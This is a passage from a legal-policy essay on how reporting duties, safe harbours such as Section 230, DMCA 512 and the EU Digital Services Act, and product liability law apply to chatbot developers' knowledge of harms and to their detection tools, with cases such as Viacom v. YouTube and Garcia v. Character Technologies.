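Legislators could settle the matter by requiring chatbot companies to report threats. McLauchlan (2026), in *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide*, notes that Canada introduced a bill in June that would make chatbot providers liable for harms. The simplest argument for a reporting duty is that the company may be the only one to have seen the threat, and that a telephone call takes little effort. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act already lets electronic communications services disclose messages to the authorities in a life-threatening emergency, although Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. A mandatory rule would turn that permission into an obligation. Federal law already imposes such a duty for child sexual abuse material, requiring providers to report what they know about but not to search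 for it.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack, and its classifier flags 90 per cent of the planners and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 450 planners and about 500,000 people who are writing thrillers, playing games or venting anger. If human reviewers dismissed 99 per cent of the false flags and kept 80 per cent of the true ones, the police would receive 360 genuine reports and about 5,000 mistaken ones. About one report in fifteen would be right, which may be enough to justify a discreet inquiry but is not enough to justify sending armed officers to every address. The *Tarasoff* court accepted unnecessary warnings to save lives, but it was thinking of a therapist who knew the patient and would warn one person.

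A duty to report can also drive people away from help. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duties to warn at different times, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5 per cent. He suggested that some patients avoid treatment, or that some therapists avoid dangerous patients. The estimate is not conclusive, because the states differ in many other ways. Chatbot users could switch to another provider, or to a model running on their own computer, where no company can see a threat. Van Rootselaar reportedly mentioned switching to another AI.

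These objections are strong against a duty to report every flag but much weaker against a duty that begins when a trained reviewer concludes that a user is seriously dangerous, because by then the reviewer has excluded most of the thriller writers. If the families' allegation about the two rejected recommendations is true, OpenAI's investigators had reached that conclusion in June 2025. A legislature that adopted such a rule would need to protect companies that report in good faith from suits by users they wrongly reported. It would also need to require reasonable care in reviewing flags, or a company could avoid the duty by employing too few reviewers to reach any conclusions.

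## Safe harbours: rules that reward ignorance and rules that reward diligence

A legislature that wants companies to look for harm can protect them from liability if they look, or if they act on what they find. Congress created the main US liability protections for online services in the 1990s, after two New York courts had made it safer for a service to leave its users' posts unread than to moderate them.

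### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe's subscribers could read *Rumorville USA*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. An outside publisher wrote it and uploaded it straight to subscribers, so CompuServe had no chance to review it first. In 1990 *Rumorville* allegedly called a rival gossip service a "new start-up scam", and the rival's owners sued both CompuServe and the publisher.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), Judge Peter Leisure compared CompuServe to a bookshop or a library. A distributor of other people's writing is liable for defamation only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statement. The Supreme Court had given a constitutional reason for such rules in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it overturned the conviction of a bookseller who had stocked an obscene novel. It reasoned that if booksellers were liable for books they had not examined, they would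 stock only what they had time to read. CompuServe won without a trial because it had no reason to know what the newsletter *Rumorville* contained.

CompuServe's competitor Prodigy sold itself as a service for families. It published rules about content, ran software that screened posts for offensive words, and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. In October 1994 an unidentified user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of fraud over a share offering. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain treated Prodigy as the publisher of that post, much as a newspaper publishes its readers' letters, because it had chosen to control what appeared on its boards and had advertised that control. Prodigy objected that users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many for its staff to read. The firm dropped the case after Prodigy apologised,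 and Porush later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

Prodigy's software could detect swear words but not libel. On Ain's reasoning, a company that installed it became legally responsible for statements it could not detect, so a cautious lawyer in 1995 would have advised any new online service to copy CompuServe.

### Section 230, clause by clause

Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, then members of the House of Representatives, drafted Section 230 of the Communications Act largely in response to *Stratton Oakmont*. Congress passed it in 1996.

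| Clause | Rule | Effect on a service that moderates |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(4) | Declares a policy of removing disincentives to develop and use filtering technology | Creates no right, but guides courts in reading the other clauses |
| (c)(1) | Nobody may treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided | Prodigy would win, whether or not it moderated |
| (c)(2)(A) | No civil liability for restricting, in good faith, material that the service considers objectionable | A user cannot recover damages because the service deleted a post |
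| (c)(2)(B) | The same protection for giving others the technical means to restrict material | Protects companies that supply filters |
| (e) | No effect on federal criminal law or intellectual property law, among other exceptions | Copyright owners can still sue |
| (f)(3) | Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it | The service has no protection for text it helped to create |

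Clause (c)(1) provides most of the protection, and the courts soon read it broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the attack, and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and complained to the company repeatedly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that clause (c)(1) barred his claim even though the company knew about the posts. Judge Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that if notice led to liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about and would avoid investigating posts voluntarily.

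Section 230 made a service's knowledge irrelevant, which ended the penalty for moderating but created no reward for it. A service that reads a complaint and ignores it has the same protection from a defamation claim as one that removes the post within an hour.

### Text that the model wrote

Section 230(c)(1) covers information that somebody else provided. The customer typed only the roof builder's name and a question, and the company's model added the claim that he has a fraud conviction, so clause (f)(3) probably makes the company a provider of that claim. The Ninth Circuit's test, from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), is whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and here the service contributed all of it. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked in passing that a program that writes poetry or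 polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and loses the protection, but the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

Developers can reply that a model derives its sentences from text that other people wrote. Their best precedent is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A Google search for Colin O'Kroley's name produced a snippet from a law report in which the end of one case, about indecency with a child, ran into the title of his unrelated lawsuit. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only shortened and displayed someone else's page. The builder's case differs because no source contained the accusation. The developers' argument is much stronger when a chatbot accurately quotes a website that is wrong.

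If clause (c)(1) does not apply, a developer cannot rely on *Cubby* either, because a company whose model wrote the sentence is not a distributor like a bookshop. Clause (c)(2)(A) may still help, because it does not require that someone else provided the material. It could protect a developer that withholds a true answer about the builder by mistake, but it does not protect one whose filter lets a false answer through.

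### The copyright safe harbour

Section 230 leaves copyright alone, and Congress made a separate bargain for it in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 512 protects companies that provide internet access, make temporary copies to speed up delivery, store users' files, or link to material elsewhere. As Ochoa sets out the conditions, a company that stores files must

- have no actual knowledge that particular material infringes;
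- be unaware of facts that make the infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge;
- remove the material quickly once it has either kind of knowledge;
- remove it quickly when a copyright owner sends a proper notice;
- earn no money directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

All four kinds of company must also adopt, and reasonably carry out, a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Protection under the statute does not depend on monitoring. The copyright owner searches for infringement and reports what it finds, and the service then has to act.

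At least one large company has failed the repeat-infringer condition. Cox, the internet provider that later won in the Supreme Court, gave subscribers thirteen strikes and rarely closed an account. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit held that Cox could not use the safe harbour because it had not reasonably carried out a termination policy.

#### *Viacom v. YouTube*

Viacom sued YouTube in 2007 over tens of thousands of clips from its television programmes. YouTube had removed clips when Viacom sent notices, but its staff had estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of the videos people watched contained copyrighted material. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that this general awareness was not enough to disqualify YouTube from the safe harbour. Both actual knowledge and "red flag" knowledge had to concern specific clips, because a service required to remove material it knew about only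 in general would have to search for it.

The court also explained that actual knowledge exists when the service itself believes that a specific clip infringes, and red-flag knowledge exists when it is aware of facts that would make the infringement of that clip obvious to a reasonable person. Like the British test of "reason to believe", the red-flag test therefore starts from facts that someone at the company has noticed, and it does not cover unread facts in a database.

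More specific evidence included a 2006 report in which Jawed Karim, a YouTube founder, named well-known programmes whose clips were still on the site. He thought the law did not require YouTube to monitor uploads, but that the company should remove blatantly illegal ones anyway. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the report and several emails concerned any of the clips in the suit. It also held that willful blindness to a specific infringement could count as knowledge.

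Other claimants complained that YouTube let only its business partners use its matching software. The court answered that a service with no duty to search does not lose safe-harbour protection by searching on behalf of only some rights holders.

On remand in 2013, Judge Louis Stanton ruled for YouTube again. Viacom conceded that it could not show which of its clips YouTube's staff had known about, and argued that YouTube should have to prove its ignorance clip by clip. Stanton refused to shift the burden to YouTube. He also rejected the argument that YouTube had taken control of infringement by policing some groups of clips and leaving others. He found that YouTube had not steered users towards infringing videos or taken part in uploading them. Viacom and YouTube settled in 2014.

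Stanton's ruling on the burden of proof favours a service that keeps few records of what its employees watch, and his ruling on control lets a service moderate half-heartedly without losing the safe harbour.

#### *Capitol Records v. Vimeo*

In *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025), a suit begun in 2009, record labels showed that Vimeo's employees had watched the videos at issue. Staff had "liked" videos containing famous songs, commented on them and put some on a channel of staff favourites. The Second Circuit still found no red-flag knowledge, because an employee may recognise a song, but an ordinary person without training in copyright cannot easily tell whether the uploader had a licence or whether the use was fair. The labels also argued that Vimeo controlled its users' infringement because it banned some kinds of video and promoted others. The court held that these choices fell short of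 the substantial influence that the statute requires. Under the opposite ruling, hosts would have been safer if they did not moderate.

Section 512 would not protect the company in the jingle case, because it covers files that users store, and here the company's own model produced the lyric. *Vimeo*'s reasoning would not easily apply either. Vimeo's staff could not know what permission each uploader had obtained, whereas a chatbot company knows whether it has bought a licence for the song that its filter matched.

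### When a shield has nothing left to protect against

A company accepts the conditions of a safe harbour only if meeting them costs less than the liability it would otherwise face. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this point in *Cox*, where the majority limited contributory infringement to services that induce infringement or have no substantial lawful use. She wrote that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Congress had offered internet providers protection if they dealt with repeat infringers. Once the Court freed them from liability for doing nothing, they had no reason to meet that condition, whatever they knew about their subscribers.

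Justice Clarence Thomas answered that the statute only creates defences, and that failing to qualify for one does not count against a company that argues its conduct was lawful. This is a good answer to the claim that Congress must have assumed internet providers were liable, but it does not address her objection about incentives.

Ochoa thinks the objection is right about access providers, but that hosts still have a strong incentive to keep removing material on notice. Hosts can still face claims for direct and vicarious infringement, and section 512 protects them from those too. Companies may also stay inside the safe harbour out of caution about the scope of *Cox*. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) think the opinion may create uncertainty about secondary liability across intellectual property law, though they also warn critics against losing sight of the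 larger picture.

The same reasoning applies to any legal shield that a legislature might offer AI developers for running a good detection tool. Many developers would accept demanding conditions for a shield against copyright claims, because a developer that counts as the direct copier is liable without fault. Few would accept such conditions for a shield against American defamation claims, because a developer can already defeat most of them by showing that nobody doubted the statement.

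### Europe's rule for voluntary searches

The European Union had a problem similar to Prodigy's. Under its earlier law, a host could lose protection by playing an "active role" in its users' content, and in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) the EU's Court of Justice held that a host could become aware of illegal listings through its own investigations. Some companies worried that they would lose protection altogether if they searched for illegal content. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, addresses this concern in three consecutive articles.

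Article 6 protects a host that does not actually know of illegal content, or that acts quickly to remove it after learning of it. To be protected from a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Under Article 7, a host does not lose this protection *solely* because it voluntarily searches for illegal content, as long as it does so "in good faith and in a diligent manner". Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor.

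Article 7 protects a host's search for illegal content but not a decision to ignore the results. If a host's staff find an illegal post, the host has knowledge of it under Article 6 and must remove it. The search must also be diligent, and a host that runs a filter but never opens the log would struggle to meet that requirement. Section 230 has no such condition, so American hosts can moderate carelessly without losing protection from defamation claims.

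The European rule arguably still leaves a host that searches worse off in one respect, because it finds illegal posts that a host without a filter may never hear about and must then remove them promptly to keep its protection. Article 16 narrows the gap by requiring hosts to accept notices from the public, and a sufficiently clear notice gives a host actual knowledge whether or not it searches. Like section 512, Article 6 concerns content that users provide, so it would not cover the builder's accusation or the jingle.

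### A duty to report without a duty to look

American law on child sexual abuse images uses a penalty instead of a safe harbour. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent abuse material must report it to the national clearing house as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024, a very large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000, or up to $1 million for a repeat offence. Under the same section, providers need not monitor users or search for the material.

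A companion section protects providers that report by barring most lawsuits and prosecutions arising from a report, except where the provider acted with intentional misconduct, malice or reckless disregard of the risk of injury. Mistaken reports can have serious consequences. In 2022, *The New York Times* described how Google had reported a San Francisco father over photographs of his toddler that he had taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

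The Fourth Amendment helps to explain why the law includes no duty to search. Courts treat scans by Google or Microsoft as private searches partly because the companies choose to run them. If Congress ordered the scans, defendants would argue that the companies were acting as government agents and needed warrants, and courts might exclude the evidence. The resulting rule still favours a provider that does not look, since it has nothing to report and faces no penalty. It is also unclear whether the duty to report covers chatbots. That duty applies to the same categories of service as the Stored Communications Act, and the Tumbler Ridge cases have left open whether that act covers ChatGPT.

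Britain is moving towards requiring platforms to search for abuse images. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the regulator Ofcom finalised rules in November under which large platforms must use tools to detect these images, including ones not yet in any database. The rules cover only content that users share publicly, and Ofcom said it had no power to make companies scan people's devices. If Parliament approves the rules, they will take effect in February 2027. Platforms subject to them could no longer gain by leaving their public posts unsearched, but they would have to deal with false alarms, which are more common for new images than for copies of known ones.

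### Shields for AI developers

Lawmakers have also written legal protections for AI. US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, to protect developers whose products professionals use. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), would limit liability for disasters. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister protect people who test models for abuse imagery.

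| | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 | British testing defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the shield | An AI error while a licensed professional is serving a client | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through certain weapons or a model's autonomous conduct | Prosecution for an act done while testing what a technology can generate |
| Condition | Publish a model card and the model's instructions; tell professionals about known failures | Publish a safety protocol and follow it before release; publish a report at release | Hold a minister's authorisation |
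| Knowledge or fault that the shield does not cover | Recklessness or willful misconduct; failure to update the documents within 30 days of discovering a material fault, if that causes harm | Intent or recklessness | Not yet settled; regulations will define the defence, and may punish breach of an authorisation's conditions |
| State | In a Senate committee since June 2025 | Back with the committee that assigns bills since May 2026 | Power to create it in force since 29 June 2026 |

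#### The RISE Act

A model card is a public document that describes a model's training data, test results and limitations. Under the bill, the card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers. The developer may black out trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety and it explains each omission in writing.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) presents the bill as keeping responsibility with doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have a duty to verify what a tool tells them. The best argument for the bill is that professionals need to know how a tool fails to verify it sensibly. A radiologist who knew how often an AI tool wrongly clears scans could decide when to look again, and could show a jury the figure.

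The bill's weakness is that much of it depends on what the developer has found out. The developer must disclose "known" limitations, and the 30-day period for updating its documents begins when it "discovers" a fault. A developer that tests its diagnostic tool every week will start many such periods, while one that stops testing after release may start none. The requirement to match industry peers only partly solves this, because a whole industry may test too little, just as most tug owners once went without radios. The developer can still be liable for recklessness, but a patient would have to show that it was aware of the danger. A patient who could not show this, and whose doctor had relied reasonably on the tool, might have nobody to sue.

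PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still before the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

#### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime "if committed by a human". Under that wording, a court need only imagine a person doing the same thing, and does not have to decide whether software can have a criminal state of mind.

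OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The best argument for the bill is that a single disaster could produce claims larger than any developer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little caution beyond a certain point. A published plan that outsiders can criticise before release might prevent more harm than awarding damages afterwards. Developers would still be liable for recklessness.

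Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, of Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

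The bill's text supports Weil's complaint. A protocol must describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and monitoring after release, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer must have followed the protocol only "prior to the release", so it could stop monitoring the day after release and keep the shield unless its conduct was reckless. Recklessness would also be harder to prove against a developer that had stopped monitoring than against one whose monitoring had detected a problem. The bill also waives the publication requirements for a new model if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated.

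The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor signed a different law, SB 315, which sets reporting standards for the danger that the largest models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Developers that have to report such dangers will find it harder to claim later that they were unaware of them.

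#### Testing for abuse imagery in Britain

British law had discouraged detection more directly than any safe harbour. A developer that prompts its own model to see whether it will produce an indecent image of a child may commit the crime of making one. The UK government concluded in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. A minister told the House of Lords that public safety organisations testing for these risks also faced significant legal jeopardy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

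Section 111 of the Act lets the government make regulations creating defences for testers whom a minister has authorised, but it protects nobody until those regulations are made. The defences can cover offences including possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults. Ministers may attach conditions, charge fees and make breaching a condition a crime punishable by a fine.

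The Act also creates an offence, not yet in force by August 2026, of making or supplying a model adapted to generate child abuse images. A person who merely possesses or supplies such a model has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A company that stores users' files is not liable if it did not know a file contained such a model and removes it promptly on finding out. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

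The testing defence is well justified because it removes a legal risk from work that nearly everyone wants done. Tight control over who may do that work is also reasonable, because testing can produce illegal images. The main objection is that testing remains optional. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes a demand for a "mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". A developer that tests may learn that its model can produce the images, and the defence covers only the testing, not a decision to release the model unchanged. A developer that wants to avoid that decision can decline to apply for authorisation.

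## Product liability: makers held to what an expert would know

A developer that never tests its model may avoid liability under a rule that depends on what the developer has discovered. Product liability, the law on injuries from defective products, removes most of that advantage because courts ask what was wrong with the product and what an expert in the field would have known about it. The maker's own awareness matters mainly to punitive damages.

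### Three kinds of defect

American product liability is state law, and many courts follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which divides defects into three kinds.

| Defect | Test | Role of knowledge | Example involving a detection tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departs from its intended design | None; the maker is liable even if it took all possible care | A filter that should check every answer about wild food stops running for an hour |
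| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe | What an expert could have foreseen | The service has no such filter, or a much weaker one than it could have had |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe | What an expert could have foreseen | The filter scores an answer as doubtful, but the user sees nothing |

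When a model makes a mistake while running exactly as the developer built it, the better view is that it has, at most, a design defect. A claimant might argue that every wrong answer is a manufacturing defect because the developer intended the answers to be right, but accepting this would turn strict liability into a guarantee of accuracy.

In most states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a safer design was practical when the company sold the product, at a reasonable cost and without creating equal dangers. That design need not have been on the market, because an expert can testify that the maker could have adopted it. If a chatbot had no detection tool, the alternative is the same chatbot with a filter. If its tool was weak, the alternative is a better filter or a lower threshold for intervening, though any extra false alarms count against that design.

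California gives claimants two easier routes, set out by its highest court in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), Adam Raine's parents rely on consumer expectations in their suit against OpenAI. That test does not depend on what anyone at the company knew, but it is hard to say what ordinary people expect of a chatbot that is usually right and warns that it may be wrong. The second route suits claims about detection tools better, because the developer holds the test data and has to justify its design choice.

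### The asbestos rule

Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers thought it dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis and the cancer mesothelioma, and died before his suit against the manufacturers came to trial. The Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for his widow in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973).

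Medical journals had reported asbestosis since the 1920s, and by the mid-1930s doctors generally accepted the danger. Yet no manufacturer had warned the insulation workers or tested how its products affected them. The court held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". The law presumes that they know what the scientific literature reports. They must also test and inspect their products and do research in proportion to the danger, rather than wait for others to report it.

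Unlike Britain's "reason to believe" test and the "red flag" test for online hosts, this rule covers facts that nobody at the company has noticed, if reasonable research would have revealed them. A chatbot company could not defend itself against an injury claim by saying it never read its safety log, because a competent expert would have read it. Keeping no log would not help either, if a careful maker would have run the tests.

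The court required makers to warn only of dangers that are reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable, and it acknowledged that this makes a warning claim resemble negligence. California's highest court likewise decided in 1991 that an asbestos maker facing such a claim may show that nobody could have known of the risk. A developer cannot test every question that users might ask, so it would have a good defence if a bizarre combination of topics produced a dangerous answer that no sensible test would have found. Wild mushrooms are a much more obvious subject to test, since people eat them and field guides warn that poisonous species resemble edible ones.

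As with threats that nobody looked for, a company that ran no tests has no embarrassing results to hand over. The claimant's expert can run those tests later, but only if the developer has kept the same model.

A low error rate does not remove the duty to warn. *Borel* relied on an earlier case about a polio vaccine that gave the disease to roughly one adult in a million. The maker should have disclosed even that risk, because it was grave enough that people would want to decide for themselves whether to take the vaccine. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that is wrong about one mushroom in ten thousand would seem to need a warning next to its answer about the mushroom.

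### After the sale

General Motors discovered that the power brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail. It sent its dealers repair kits but did not tell the owners. One of the cars hit a mechanic in a garage, and he lost a leg. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the company should have warned owners once it learned of the defect.

The Restatement now recognises a duty to warn after sale, though not every state does. The duty arises if

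- the seller knows or reasonably should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the seller can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it;
- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Carmakers often struggle to find the current owners of old cars, but a chatbot company has its users' accounts and often their past conversations. If it learned in May that its model had been calling a poisonous species edible since January, it could search for the users who had received that answer and write to them. Users may dislike such a search, but it could be automated so that staff need not see anyone's conversations. Because the duty to warn covers what the seller should know, leaving many complaints unread would not excuse a failure to warn users.

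The Restatement generally does not require a maker to recall or upgrade products it has already sold. This limit offers little protection to a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers, because a court could treat each new answer as a new supply of the product.

#### Later improvements as evidence

A company that strengthens its filter after an accident may worry that a jury will treat the change as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. They may still use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

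The feasibility exception could let a claimant tell the jury about a check on every answer that the developer had since added, if the developer argued, as OpenAI did in *Walters*, that such checking was not feasible. The rule covers only measures taken after the claimant's own injury. If a developer improves its filter in March, and in April the old version harms a customer of a deployer that has not updated, the rule does not exclude evidence of the improvement.

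Rule 407 also does not generally cover investigations. Many federal courts admit a company's analysis of an accident but exclude evidence of the repair that followed. A developer that runs a new classifier over old conversations after a death may therefore create evidence against itself, though its lawyers may be able to keep some of the work confidential.

California's courts apply a state rule that gives companies less protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's highest court allowed claimants in strict liability cases to use later improvements to a product as evidence. It reasoned that a mass producer would not forgo an improvement, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep that improvement out of evidence. Families suing OpenAI in California's state courts could therefore try to introduce evidence of changes the company made to ChatGPT after their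 relatives died.

### Is a chatbot a product?

These rules apply only to products. The Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property but includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas and words as products, as the Ninth Circuit did with the mushroom encyclopedia.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas or expressions within it.

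Conway drew on a Florida case in which Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver and caused a crash. That claim concerned how the app worked, not any message in it. Garcia similarly complained that Character.AI did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The company replied that the harm came from the conversations. Conway answered that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

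That reasoning helps claims about missing detection tools, since a filter is a design feature. But it may go too far, because almost any harmful sentence is "possible" when no filter stopped it, and a claimant could turn every complaint about content into one about design. A sensible limit would be to require the claimant to describe a general feature that would have protected users from a class of foreseeable harm, such as a check on answers about eating wild plants and fungi, rather than a rule against the one sentence that caused the injury.

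Garcia alleged that Google employees had studied the dangers of the model on which the app was based. Her claim that Google aided and abetted the wrong required actual knowledge, and Conway treated the alleged research as enough to plead it. Garcia's separate claim that Google was liable as a component maker did not depend on what its staff had found.

The court took Garcia's allegations as true in its ruling, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the case as extending to AI the courts' approach to social media, which is to examine the design of particular functions.

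In February 2026 the California Superior Court placed the Raine suit and others under coordinated management as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The National Law Review counts twelve cases, which allege among other things that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safety testing. The proceeding's name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argued in Florida in October that it is not.

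One pending suit closely resembles the mushroom case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who says that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The false advice itself allegedly caused the harm, so design will be harder to separate from expression in his case than it was in Garcia's.

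#### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. In 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, whose findings declare that they are. The bill would let injured people, the federal attorney general and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court.

The bill defines design to include training, testing and auditing, so a claimant could challenge the developer's failure to test as well as the finished model. The claimant would usually have to prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". For a missing warning, the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it given the science at the time. Developers could not use their terms of service to limit their liability unreasonably.

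The bill judges a product's design as of its sale or distribution, and its warnings as of when it left the developer's control, but a chatbot on the developer's own servers never clearly leaves that control. The bill also counts reputational injury as harm, so the roof builder could sue under it. One of its claims imposes strict liability, which would conflict with *Gertz* for false statements on matters of public concern, because *Gertz* requires some fault.

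The AI LEAD Act would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, but it will lapse unless Congress passes it by January 2027. Other proposals are less advanced. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The headline of a Reuters report, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), suggests a narrower duty, limited to known risks. Such a duty would again give developers an advantage if they did not look for risks, which the AI LEAD Act avoids by covering harm they "should have foreseen".

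### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It replaces a directive from 1985 and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the earlier rules, but a substantial update can make an old system count as a new product.

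A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose a better design. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer under the text box would not protect the developer of a defective AI tool. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For safety devices such as smoke alarms, courts should consider whether the device failed to do its job, which suggests that a company selling a detection tool could be liable when the tool misses a danger.

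The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and loss of data not used professionally. It does not compensate the songwriter whose lyric the jingle copied or the roof builder whose reputation was damaged.

#### Evidence and presumptions

Under the directive, claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the maker to compile or classify existing data into a new document. For example, a developer could have to sort its records of wrong answers about mushrooms. Courts must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

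Courts must presume a defect if the maker does not disclose the evidence, breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or sells a product that obviously malfunctions. The same presumption applies to a product that lacks logging required by European or national law. By contrast, YouTube benefited in *Viacom v. YouTube* from having no record of which clips its staff had watched.

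The presumption that matters most for AI applies when technical complexity makes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that the defect or causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works inside. The maker can contest each of these points.

#### What science could not discover

Under the directive, a maker escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is measured by the most advanced accessible knowledge, not by what the maker actually knew. The test is stricter than the one in *Borel*, which holds a maker to what reasonable foresight would have revealed. Member states may keep or introduce exceptions that remove the defence for certain products.

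A maker is also held to knowledge that emerges after launch, for as long as the product remains within its control, and a maker that can still supply updates has control. Suppose that a developer launches a chatbot in 2027 and can still update it when researchers publish a reliable way to detect dangerous medical answers in 2028. If the chatbot then harms someone in 2029, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the method was unknown in 2027. However, a better product or a later update does not by itself prove a defect.

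### The mushroom under both laws

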